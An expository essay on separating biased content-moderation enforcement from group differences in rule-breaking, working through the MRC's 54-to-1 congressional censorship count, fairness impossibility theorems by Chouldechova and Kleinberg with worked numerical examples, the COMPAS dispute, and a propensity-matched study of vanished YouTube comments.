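# Telling biased enforcement apart from different rates of rule-breaking in automated moderation

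## Why does a gap in enforcement not show bias?

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing them, labelling them or suspending the accounts behind them. On large platforms, software does much of this work. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, describe the usual arrangement as a hybrid in which a filtering program picks out candidates and human reviewers make the final decision. Other systems act without human review, as when a spam filter moves an email or a language model declines a request. The term *enforcer* covers classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), human reviewers, mixes of the two, and language models that may refuse requests.

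Enforcers often act against one group more than another, such as the supporters of one party. This may be because the enforcer treats the groups unequally, because the groups break the rules at different rates, or both. Much of the public argument about moderation relies on counts of enforcement actions, but no one can tell from a count which of these explanations is correct.

### The 54-to-1 claim

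In October 2021 the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative American organisation that monitors the news media and technology companies, published a count of this kind. *STUDY* (Schemmel, 2021) reported that social media companies had censored Republican and Democratic members of Congress at a ratio of 54 to 1. The figure covered the last two congressional delegations and came from CensorTrack, a database that MRC staff compile. Many of the cases concerned COVID-19 or the 2020 election. A September version of the article had put the ratio at 53 to 1. Frederick (2021), a Heritage Foundation researcher, listed that version among examples of "information manipulation" by the platforms in *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, testimony to a House subcommittee.

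The ratio carries some weight because Republicans and Democrats held roughly similar numbers of seats in those years, so group size does not explain the gap. But the ratio does not show how often members of each party posted, how many of their posts broke the rules then in force, or how many of the enforcement actions were mistakes.

Two of Twitter's suspensions of Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia show how a count can hide differences between cases. Twitter said its automated systems had suspended her account in error in March 2021, according to Snopes' *Did Twitter Suspend Marjorie Taylor Greene?*. That July, it suspended her for 12 hours over posts that it said broke its policy on misleading information about the coronavirus, a case Hall described for the MRC in *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene (R-GA)*. A tally counts these suspensions equally, even though Twitter admitted the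 first was wrong and judging the second depends on what she posted and whether the rule was a good one.

Greene also accounts for a large part of the total. Christianity Daily's *Big Tech Censors Conservatives In Congress More Than It Does Liberals 53-1* quotes the September article as counting at least 30 actions against her, including five Twitter suspensions and warning labels on at least 24 tweets. The count included only one Democrat. If the 53 is a number of actions, as the wording suggests, counting Greene only once would reduce it to 24 or fewer.

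The ratio also depends on how cases got into the database. AFA Journal's *New MRC platform monitors censorship* (2020) announced CensorTrack as a website to counter the censorship of conservative voices, and people who look for censored conservatives will find more of them than of anyone else. This probably does not explain the whole ratio, since the suspension of a sitting Democratic member would have made the news. But a warning label on a single tweet is much easier to miss, and at least 24 of the 53 cases were labels.

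The MRC's opponents have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of number. In 2020 the MRC counted 65 actions against Donald Trump's accounts and none against Joe Biden's. Molloy, writing for the liberal watchdog Media Matters in *No, it's not proof of "bias"*, replied that rules "disproportionately affect rulebreakers". That may well be right, but the count establishes neither that explanation nor bias. NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights went further in a February 2021 report and called the charge of anti-conservative animus "itself a form of disinformation", arguing that no trustworthy large-scale study had found that platforms removed content for ideological reasons. The lack of such a study is a good reason to doubt the charge but a weaker reason to call it false, because outsiders have had so little data to study.

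Comparing percentages instead of raw counts is still not enough to show bias. The NRSC, the campaign committee of Senate Republicans, cited a North Carolina State University study which found that Gmail's spam filter marked under 10.12% of left-wing candidates' emails as spam and up to 77.2% of right-wing candidates' emails. These percentages account for the number of emails from each side, but not for how many of those emails were actually spam.

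Similar arguments are still being made. In 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, asked the public for examples of platform censorship. The MRC offered CensorTrack, which by then held more than 8,000 cases, according to NewsBusters' *FTC Chairman Asks Censorship Examples* (2025). In February 2026 the Office of Senator Blackburn cited another MRC count, which found that none of 620 top stories on Apple News came from a right-leaning outlet. On the other side, *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025), a review of eight years of research for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, concluded that unequal moderation follows from unequal behaviour by users. Unlike the MRC's counts, that conclusion draws on studies that tried to measure the behaviour.

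### What an enforcement rate contains

A group's *violation rate*, or base rate, is the share of its posts that break the rule. Its *enforcement rate* is the share of its posts that the enforcer acts against. The *detection rate*, which statisticians call the true positive rate, is the share of violating posts that the enforcer acts against. The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted posts that it acts against. *Precision* is the share of the enforcer's actions that are against violating posts.

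Actual violation and detection rates can be far from what one would guess. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets broke Twitter's rule against hate speech. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Non-hateful tweets had disappeared almost as often, so most of the hateful tweets that were gone had probably disappeared for reasons unrelated to hate, and the true detection rate was likely well below 20%.

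Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the automated chat filter on the live-streaming platform Twitch, by sending over 107,000 comments through it in closed channels. At its strictest setting, it flagged 22% of the hateful comments. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. The researchers chose those harmless comments because they were hard to classify, so 89.5% is not the false positive rate for ordinary chat, but it does show how much that rate can vary with the kind of post.

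Every action hits either a violating post or a permitted one. The enforcement rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

enforcement rate = violation rate × detection rate + (1 − violation rate) × false positive rate

An outsider usually knows only the left-hand side of the equation, and often doesn't know even that. The right-hand side has three unknowns for each group, and infinitely many combinations of them give the same total.

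### Two worlds with the same counts

Suppose that groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts. In world one, 10% of A's posts and 5% of B's break the rule. For both groups, the enforcer detects 80% of violations and wrongly removes 1% of permitted posts. In world two, 5% of each group's posts break the rule. The enforcer treats B as before, but it detects 95% of A's violations and wrongly removes 415 of A's permitted posts.

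| | World one, A | World one, B | World two, A | World two, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Violating posts removed | 800 | 400 | 475 | 400 |
| Permitted posts | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 4.4% | 1% |
| Permitted posts removed | 90 | 95 | 415 | 95 |
| **All posts removed** | **890** | **495** | **890** | **495** |
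| Enforcement rate | 8.9% | 4.95% | 8.9% | 4.95% |

Someone looking only at removals would count 890 against 495 in both worlds. But only the enforcer in world two is biased, meaning that a post's chance of removal depends on its author as well as its content.

Group A's 395 extra removals have different causes in the two worlds. In world one, they result entirely from A's extra violations. Multiplying the 5-percentage-point gap in violation rates by 0.79, the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate, gives the 3.95-point gap in enforcement rates. In world two, the extra removals are 75 violations and 320 permitted posts that the enforcer would have left up if B had posted them.

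The violation rates in this example are high, and the raw gap is even harder to interpret at realistic ones. Tonneau and colleagues found a rate of 0.29%, at which 10,000 posts contain 29 violations. An enforcer with the settings of world one would remove 23 of them, along with about 100 permitted posts. Doubling the group's violation rate would add about 23 removals, while doubling the false positive rate would add about 100. A real platform would have to keep its false positive rate far below 1% for such a rare offence, but when violations are rare, a small difference in treatment can still produce as large a gap as a big difference in behaviour.

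Critics cannot assume that two groups break the rules equally often. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which describes how a team at Facebook checked its own systems, calls differences in base rates "extremely common" in areas where people worry about fairness, and it includes content moderation among those areas. A platform's defenders cannot assume equal treatment either, given errors as large as AutoMod's.

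Telling biased enforcement apart from different rates of rule-breaking takes more information than the number of enforcement actions against each group. A *benchmark test* compares enforcement rates between groups, usually after adjusting for relevant differences such as what the posts contained. An *outcome test* compares how often the enforcement actions against each group prove justified.

### Four places where unfairness can enter

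In the invented example, everyone knows which posts are violations. On a real platform, before the enforcer acts, somebody has to write the rule, somebody has to judge what breaks it, and something determines which posts are examined. Bakalar and colleagues separate these steps because different people have to fix them. For example, a policy team can rewrite a narrow rule, and engineers can repair a model. A mistake in an early step can also affect later ones. In the anti-bullying system they use as an example, human labellers' judgements lead directly to removals and also train a model, which then ranks posts for review and removes the most obvious cases itself.

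A rule may affect one group more than another even if the enforcer applies it without error. Macpherson notes that during the pandemic and the 2020 election, most platforms chose authorities such as the World Health Organization and local election offices as their standard, and users who contradicted those authorities broke the rules. Frederick criticizes that choice in her testimony. She points out that platforms suppressed the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, which later became an acceptable subject of discussion. A person can accept that Republicans broke these rules more often and still think the rules unfair. Error rates cannot settle that dispute because they measure only whether the rules were applied correctly.

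Auditors check the enforcer against *labels*, the recorded judgements of whether each item violates the rules, so skewed labels make a skewed enforcer look accurate. People differ in which comments they want removed. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), the predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal was 0.39 for Asian participants and 0.35 for Black participants, both higher than for White participants who rated the same comments.

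Unfairness can also come from which posts get examined. Many platforms rely on users to flag posts, and users may flag what they dislike. *Spiral of Silence* (2025), a theoretical model of moderation, warns that a system driven by flags can suppress content because it is unpopular with a dominant group rather than because it is harmful. Staffing also affects what gets examined. When Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderation using Twitter's reported reviewer numbers, exposure to hate fell meaningfully for English, French and German users, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated".

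Suppose that in world one reviewers look at every post from A but only a random half of B's posts, and judge whatever they see by the same standard. B's detection rate falls to 40%, its false positive rate to 0.5%, and its removals from 495 to about 248. The ratio of A's removals to B's doubles from 1.8 to 3.6, even though no reviewer judged a post unfairly.

The decision comes last, and it is what most people mean when they call an enforcer biased. A classifier typically gives each post a score, and the enforcer acts when the estimated probability of violation reaches a *threshold*. Removing A's posts at 60% and B's only at 90% would be the most direct kind of bias. Applying the same score threshold to both groups can still be biased, because the scores may lack *calibration*, the property that posts with the same score violate equally often whichever group they come from. If A's posts with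 a score of 0.8 violate half the time and B's nearly always, the same threshold holds A to a harsher standard. Bakalar and colleagues argue for equal thresholds, measured in true probabilities, provided that an error of a given kind does equal harm whichever group it affects. The platform must first decide whether the harm is equal, which is a question of values.

These gaps can arise without anyone intending them. AutoMod caught 12.3% of the hateful comments about race, ethnicity and religion, compared with 22% of hateful comments overall. When Shukla and colleagues added slurs to hateful messages, it removed all of the messages. AutoMod appears to respond more to particular words than to meaning. Such a filter protects some targets of hate less well than others, and it also blocks people who use slurs about themselves with pride.

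### Posts, accounts and requests

The size of an enforcement gap can depend on the unit used to measure it, such as posts or users. For the same rule on Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that 20.4% of hateful tweets were gone after five months, but that Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted hate.

Platforms often link posts and accounts through strikes, which can magnify a gap. Axios reported in *Marjorie Taylor Greene suspended from Facebook for 24 hours* (2022) that Twitter permanently suspended one of Greene's accounts in January 2022 under a system that bans accounts for repeated violations of its COVID-19 policy. Suppose that in world one each account posts 100 items, every post in a group has the same chance of removal, and the platform bans an account at its eighth removal. Group A averages 8.9 removals per account and group B 4.95, so about two thirds of A's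 accounts are banned but only about one in eight of B's. The ratio between the groups is 1.8 for posts and more than 5 for accounts, even though the enforcer treated everyone alike.

The gap can also shrink when accounts are counted instead of posts. If a few prolific accounts commit most of a group's violations, as may have happened in the MRC's count, the group will look much worse by posts. Accounts are probably the right unit for asking whether a platform silences a party's supporters, while posts are the right unit for asking whether it removes the party's arguments.

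With language models, the unit is a request. One user can send thousands, in many wordings, and nobody outside the company sees all the requests users send. Researchers therefore tend to write their own, often as *paired prompts*, which are two requests that differ only in the political side they serve. The resulting refusal rate applies to the researchers' requests, which may be very different from what users ask.

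### When equal rates hide bias

Neither a gap in enforcement rates nor the absence of one is enough to establish whether moderation is fair. Jiang and colleagues distinguish *independence*, which requires the chance of moderation to be the same for left and right, from *separation*, which requires equal chances only among items that are alike in the respects that justify moderation, such as hate speech. They write that independence may be unachievable "and even undesirable" if toxic content is unevenly spread across the political spectrum.

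Suppose A violates at 10% and B at 5%, as in world one, and the enforcer treats A as it did there, removing 890 of A's posts. If it treats B as harshly as it treated A in world two, with 95% detection and 415 wrongful removals, it also removes 890 of B's posts. Both groups then have the same enforcement rate, 8.9%, but a permitted post from B is more than four times as likely to be removed as a permitted post from A.

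Leniency can also make biased enforcement look equal. If the enforcer treats B normally and removes 495 of its posts, it can remove the same number from A by letting its detection rate for A's violations drop to 40.5%, with the false positive rate still at 1%. This gives no author grounds for complaint, but it harms the readers and targets of the 595 violating posts from A that stay up. An even-handed enforcer would have left up 200.

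A platform under pressure to show equal enforcement rates could reach them in either of these ways. It could not, in general, equalize every other measure of fairness too, because some of those measures conflict when violation rates differ. An observer who judged fairness by whether enforcement rates were equal would approve of both these enforcers and condemn the one in world one.

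## Which error rates can be equal when violation rates differ?

The conflict between measures of fairness became widely known through a dispute about American courts. Some courts use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be arrested again. Judges may consult the score when deciding whether to jail someone before a hearing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests and called the program biased against Black people. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the figures behind the charge. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as high risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating proved right about equally often for both races.

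Both claims were true. In content moderation terms, COMPAS had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants, but roughly equal precision. Two papers from the autumn of 2016 showed that it could not have had equal rates of every kind, because the groups' rearrest rates differed (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants).

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied instruments that sort cases into two classes, such as high and low risk. Her result follows from counting, so it holds however the instrument works. To derive it for content moderation, suppose a group publishes N posts, of which a share p violates the rule.

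1. The group has N × p violating posts. The enforcer correctly removes N × p × detection rate of them.
2. For each correct removal, there are (1 − precision) / precision wrongful ones. At 80% precision, for example, there is one wrongful removal for every four correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrongful removals: N × p × detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision.
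4. The false positive rate is that number divided by the number of permitted posts, N × (1 − p). N cancels out.

The result is:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

The first factor is the odds of violation, the number of violating posts per permitted post. If two groups have the same precision and detection rate, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds.

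In world one, the violation rates are 10% for A and 5% for B, so the odds of a violation are 1/9 for A and 1/19 for B. The enforcer has the same error rates for both groups, so its precision must differ between them. It is wrong in 90 of A's 890 removals (10.1%) and 95 of B's 495 (19.2%).

Suppose the platform wants removals to be equally reliable for both groups and keeps detection at 80%. By the identity, the enforcer can then wrongly remove only 1/19 × 90/800 × 0.8, or 0.47%, of B's permitted posts (45 posts), compared with 1% of A's.

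The platform could instead require equal precision and equal false positive rates, and let detection rates differ. It would then have to lower A's precision to B's level by detecting only 37.9% of A's violations instead of 80%. It could not raise B's precision to A's level, because with 95 wrongful removals B would need 844 correct ones, and B has only 500 violating posts.

| What the enforcer equalizes | Detection rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Share of removals that are wrong, A / B | Posts removed, A / B |
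|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates (world one) | 80% / 80% | 1% / 1% | 10.1% / 19.2% | 890 / 495 |
| Precision and detection | 80% / 80% | 1% / 0.47% | 10.1% / 10.1% | 890 / 445 |
| Precision and false positive rate | 37.9% / 80% | 1% / 1% | 19.2% / 19.2% | 469 / 495 |

People who count removals would probably criticize the enforcer in the last row least, since the totals are nearly equal, but it leaves up 621 of A's 1,000 violating posts. Chouldechova calculated the effect of the same option on COMPAS. Matching the false positive rates at the precision observed for white defendants would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants whom the police later arrested, compared with the actual 28%. She suggests that letting precision differ may be best in at least some cases, because unequal error rates lead to heavier average penalties for one group.

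An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the data can often find bias against whichever group they like. In world one, A's higher enforcement rate suggests bias against A, while B's higher share of wrongful removals suggests bias against B. Restricting the auditor to measures of error does not solve this. If the enforcer wrongly removed 70 of B's permitted posts instead of 95, B's false positive rate would be 0.74%, below A's 1%, but 14.9% of B's removals would be wrong, compared with 10.1% of A's. One critic could accurately report that the platform is harder on innocent A users, and another that its removals of B's posts are less reliable. An audit is much more convincing if the auditor commits to a measure in advance.

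### The theorem about scores

Many enforcers score a post before anyone decides what to do with it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. In their model, the scorer sees certain features of each case and already knows what share of cases with those features are positive (here, violations). Real enforcers have to estimate that share, so the assumption is generous and makes the negative result stronger. The scorer sorts cases into bins and gives each bin a score, which should meet three conditions:

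- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, 30% of the posts with a score of 0.3 violate, 80% of those with a score of 0.8, and so on.
- *Balance for the negative class*: permitted posts have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: violating posts have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal false positive rates and equal detection rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal violation rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

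The violation rates of world one are enough to show why. Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to its number of violations, which is 1,000 for A and 500 for B. Let x be the average score of a permitted post and y the average score of a violating one. Balance means that x and y are the same for both groups, so:

9,000x + 1,000y = 1,000

9,500x + 500y = 500

The first equation gives y = 1 − 9x and the second gives y = 1 − 19x. Both hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every permitted post scores 0 and every violating post scores 1.

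When violation rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One solution gives every post the same score, equal to the shared violation rate. This meets all three conditions but can't distinguish posts that break the rules from posts that don't. Equal violation rates make equal treatment possible but don't guarantee it, as the biased enforcer in world two shows.

Chouldechova's version has an exception that does not require perfect prediction. If precision is 100% for both groups, the middle factor of her identity is zero, and so are both false positive rates. An enforcer that caught 80% of each group's violations and never removed a permitted post would have equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across the groups. It would still fail calibration, which also covers the posts left up, because 2.2% of A's remaining posts would violate the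 rules, against 1.0% of B's. A platform that automatically removes only unmistakable violations may come close to this exception.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal violation rates or nearly perfect prediction. The conflict can be mild in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to equality on the conflicting measures.

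Rare violations make nearly equal error rates more likely, at least when the rates are compared by difference rather than ratio. Suppose 0.29% of one group's posts are hateful, the rate Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, and 0.58% of another's. With 90% precision and 80% detection for both groups, the false positive rates are 0.026% and 0.052%. The difference is only 26 in every 100,000 permitted posts, but a permitted post from the second group is still twice as likely to be removed.

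*Base rate tracking* is a weaker condition than calibration. It requires only that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their violation rates do. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that it still conflicts with equal error rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) found another weakening of calibration, which they call spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates. According to a summary of earlier results in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), any two of equal enforcement rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when violation rates differ.

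*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal precision can hold together when people change their behaviour in response to a rule. By Chouldechova's identity, this requires the groups to end up breaking the rule equally often, unless the enforcer makes no wrongful removals. An auditor has to work with current violation rates, even though a platform may hope they will become equal.

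### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

An enforcer that ignores who wrote a post can still produce unequal false positive rates. Suppose a filter reads only the wording and removes "abusive" posts, 90% of which violate the rule in both groups. It leaves up "heated" posts, 20% of which violate the rule in both groups, and all other posts, none of which do. Groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts. A publishes 1,000 abusive and 500 heated posts, and B publishes half as many of each, so the violation rates are again 10% and 5%. The filter wrongly removes 100 of A's 9,000 permitted posts and 50 of B's 9,500, which gives false positive rates of 1.1% and 0.5%.

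Long argues that a gap like this is not unfair in itself. His main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course, where every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

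Filbert, a section 2 student who wrongly got a B, complains that being in his section made this mistake four times as likely. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where a B would have been just as likely to be wrong. Long argues that students have no complaint of unfairness between groups if they have no reason to prefer being in the other group. The section treated unfairly can also have the lower false positive rate. If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which three were wrong, its false positive rate would be 15%, still below section 2's 40%.

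With a calibrated score, equalizing error rates generally means setting a stricter threshold for the group that breaks the rule less often, and Long objects to this too. To raise B's false positive rate to A's, the wording filter would have to remove about 69 of B's heated posts while leaving up all of A's, even though a heated post is equally likely to break the rule in either group. Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook similarly argue that equalizing error rates this way implies that harassment does less harm when it comes from the group that harasses more.

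I think Long's argument works for the filter, which would treat a post the same way whatever name it appeared under. It works less well when nobody knows how the enforcer makes its decisions. Suppose the teacher misreads good papers from section 2 because she expects them to be weak. Filbert would then have good reason to prefer section 1, and the counts could be exactly the same. Equal precision cannot show that a paper would have received the same grade in the other section.

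Bakalar and colleagues object on practical grounds that a group's false positive rate depends on how many obviously harmless posts it publishes. No moderation system will remove "Happy birthday!", but every birthday greeting counts as a permitted post. If A's members in world one also sent each other 9,000 greetings, A's false positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%, even though the decisions on all its other posts stayed the same.

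Detection rates have a similar weakness, which people could exploit. Suppose A's worst members add 1,000 blatant violations and the enforcer catches them all, raising A's detection rate from 80% to 90%. An enforcer committed to equal detection rates would then have to let through 200 more of A's original violations to bring the rate back to 80%.

Comparing similar cases can partly answer the birthday objection. Among defendants with no later arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. Easy cases therefore did not explain the whole gap, although Black and white defendants who looked alike on those measures may still have had different rearrest rates.

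The argument for equal error rates starts with people who are wrongly punished. The enforcer with equal precision and detection is 2.1 times as likely to remove a permitted post from A as one from B, although the post's author has done nothing wrong and cannot control what the rest of the group posts. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) call unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment". They argue for measuring it where reliable labels exist, and for choosing which type of error to equalize by the harm it causes. For pretrial detention they suggest equal false positive rates, citing the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

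In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that precision bears on what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what we do to them. What we should do also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby who was in a house with a bat, even though the baby almost certainly does not have rabies, because untreated rabies is fatal. She concludes that an imbalance between the two kinds of error is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfair.

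This is closer to Long's position than it first appears. He accepts that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of bad scores, and that the harm from many wrongful detentions in one community can compound. Both would investigate a large gap in those rates. They differ more on how much weight equal precision deserves after that.

Long considers calibration necessary but not sufficient for fairness when errors are equally bad for everyone. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that whether it is necessary depends on how people use the scores. In their first example, a film service accurately estimates whether women will like a film but gives men inaccurate estimates. Men waste more evenings on films they dislike, so the lack of calibration is unfair to them. In their second, a judge uses different thresholds for men and women to equalize the error rates.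 The ratings are no longer calibrated, but innocent men and innocent women are equally likely to be imprisoned, and Loi and Heitz see no discrimination.

Removing posts is more like the judge's case than the film service's, because the platform decides for other people. But the only harm counted in the judge example is to people wrongly kept in prison. In moderation, leaving violating posts up also harms readers and the people targeted, which makes different thresholds harder to justify. A warning label that tells readers a post is probably false is more like the film service's score, since readers need it to mean the same thing whoever wrote the post.

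The best error rate to equalize may therefore vary within one platform. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention. By the same reasoning, a platform might care most about missed violations when software sends posts to human reviewers, and about wrongful removals when software deletes posts itself.

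### What the theorems do not excuse

The identity also gives the expected size of the gap, so a platform cannot dismiss a gap just by saying that some gap was inevitable. In Broward County, the odds of rearrest were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. With equal precision and detection rates, the false positive rate would also have been about 1.6 times as high, but it was 1.9 times as high. The excess arose mainly because COMPAS detected 72% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and only 52% of the white ones, a difference that the theorem permits but does not require.

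When detection is equal, a higher violation rate gives A either a higher false positive rate or more reliable removals. Suppose the enforcer detects 80% of violations in both groups but wrongly removes 3% of A's permitted posts and 0.47% of B's. Then 25% of A's removals are wrong, against 10.1% of B's. A fares worse on both measures, and the difference in violation rates cannot explain that by itself. This would not prove bias, since A's posts might be harder to judge, but the platform would have to show that they are.

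The theorems also don't prevent a platform from making fewer mistakes. If precision rose from 89.9% to 98% for both groups and detection stayed at 80%, the false positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.18% for A and from 0.47% to 0.09% for B. A's permitted posts would still face about twice the risk of wrongful removal that B's do, but far fewer people in both groups would wrongly lose a post.

These comparisons assume that the labels are correct. Chouldechova warns that rearrest is an imperfect record of reoffending, because the police fail to identify many offenders and may catch more of them in one group than in another. Errors in moderation labels can also hide the platform's bias. If the labellers in world two shared the enforcer's bias and marked the 415 permitted posts it removed from A as violations, A's recorded violation rate would rise from 5% to 9.15%, and its recorded false positive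 rate would fall to zero.

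## Does the gap remain when similar content is compared?

Computing error rates requires labels, which researchers outside a platform rarely have. They often have the text of the posts and some facts about where each post appeared. A benchmark test can use these features, called *controls*, in place of labels by comparing only posts that are alike in, for example, swearing or false claims. If the platform removes A's posts more often overall, but no more often than similar posts from B, the features account for the gap. If a gap remains, it may come from bias or from an unmeasured difference between the posts.

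### Comments that vanished from YouTube

In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) ran a test of this kind on comments under YouTube videos that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had examined. They took a January 2018 copy of the comments, downloaded the comments again in June, and counted every one that had disappeared as moderated.

The study assigned each video a political leaning using existing scores for websites. A site scored −1 if only Democrats shared it on Twitter and 1 if only Republicans did. The study then used Google to find each site's YouTube channel. The resulting sample had 258 videos from 91 channels, with 84,068 comments, about 3.2% of which had disappeared.

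Under left-leaning videos 2.35% of comments vanished, and under right-leaning videos 4.20%, which is 79% more. In their 2020 paper, Jiang and colleagues used the same data to test independence and separation as hypotheses. The raw figures clearly reject independence, since the two rates differ. Separation, which compares only like with like, can be written as

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

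where J stands for the features that could justify removal.

They put fourteen variables into J:

- eight kinds of word that a comment might contain: swear words (including slurs), laughter, emoji, accusations of lying or propaganda, officials' titles, American places, other countries, and personal words such as "your";
- the video's views, likes per view and dislikes per view, each in four bands;
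- whether the channel was politically extreme, meaning that its score was beyond 0.5 in either direction;
- whether the fact-checkers had found the video true, and whether the comment came before or after the fact-check.

The obvious method would be to compare comments that agree on all fourteen. But the variables have 131,072 possible combinations, more than the number of comments, so many comments would have no counterpart. Jiang and colleagues used *propensity-score matching* instead, which reduces the fourteen variables to one number:

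1. They fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict from J whether a comment was under a right-leaning video. This probability is the comment's propensity score. A comment with a swear word under a false and widely disliked video might score 0.8, for example.
2. They matched each comment with the two comments from the other side whose scores were closest to its own.
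3. They compared how often the matched comments had vanished and averaged the differences.
4. They repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data to see how far chance alone could move the average.

The statisticians Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that matching on a single score is enough to balance all the measured features. Among comments with the same score, these features have the same distribution on both sides, so neither side has more swearing or more false videos. The theorem does not cover features that nobody measured.

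After matching, the gap disappeared, with estimated comment removal rates of 2.51% for left-leaning videos and 2.52% for right-leaning ones. Comments were still removed more often under videos from extreme channels than from centrist ones (3.57% against 2.36%), and under false videos than true ones (3.32% against 1.17%). Jiang and colleagues concluded that right-leaning videos lost more comments because more of them were extreme or false and because the comments under them contained more of the language that triggers removal.

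### How strong is the null result?

The 2019 paper goes too far in describing the theory of anti-conservative bias as "refuted", because a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. The result is still informative because the interval for the difference was narrow, from −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points. At the upper end, right-leaning videos would lose about 6% more comments than comparable left-leaning ones, far below the raw figure of 79%.

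The true margin of error is probably wider. Comments under one video share a topic, an audience and an owner who can delete them, and political leaning varies only between channels. The study's effective sample size is therefore closer to the 91 channels than to the 84,068 comments.

It is also puzzling that both matched rates are around 2.5%, when 3.2% of all comments vanished. Either the matched sample underrepresents the comments most likely to vanish, or differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The comparison of extreme and centrist channels does not have this problem, because its two matched rates average 3.2% when weighted by the number of comments.

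Jiang and colleagues found that using a different dictionary to classify words made little difference to the result. They also tested whether the result would hold if the fact-checkers were biased against conservatives, by re-rating right-leaning videos more generously. The result held when they assumed a slight bias, but moderation appeared biased against right-leaning videos when they assumed a bias so strong that even "half true" conservative videos should have counted as true.

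The choice of political cut-offs mattered more. Many channels score near zero, where "left" and "right" mean little. When the researchers dropped those channels, the finding of no difference no longer held, and the bias pointed left at some cut-offs and right at others. Lowering the boundary for an extreme channel from 0.5 to 0.3 produced a significant difference of 0.37 points. They call this practically minimal, but it is about 15% of the matched removal rate. They are right that a bias that keeps changing direction does not support the conservative complaint, but it is also weak evidence of equal treatment.

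### Whose comment was it, and who deleted it?

The study assigns a political leaning to the video and not to the commenter, whose own leaning can be very different. *F*** You Biden* (2026), an analysis of election posts on X, found that Republicans wrote a large majority of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote a minority of the replies to Republican ones.

Suppose YouTube removed 3% of conservatives' comments and 2% of liberals' comments that were otherwise alike. If conservatives wrote 90% of the comments under right-leaning videos and half of those under left-leaning videos, the removal rates would be 2.9% and 2.5%. A 50% difference in how YouTube treated people would look like a 16% difference between videos. If conservatives wrote the same share of comments under both kinds of video, the difference between videos would disappear.

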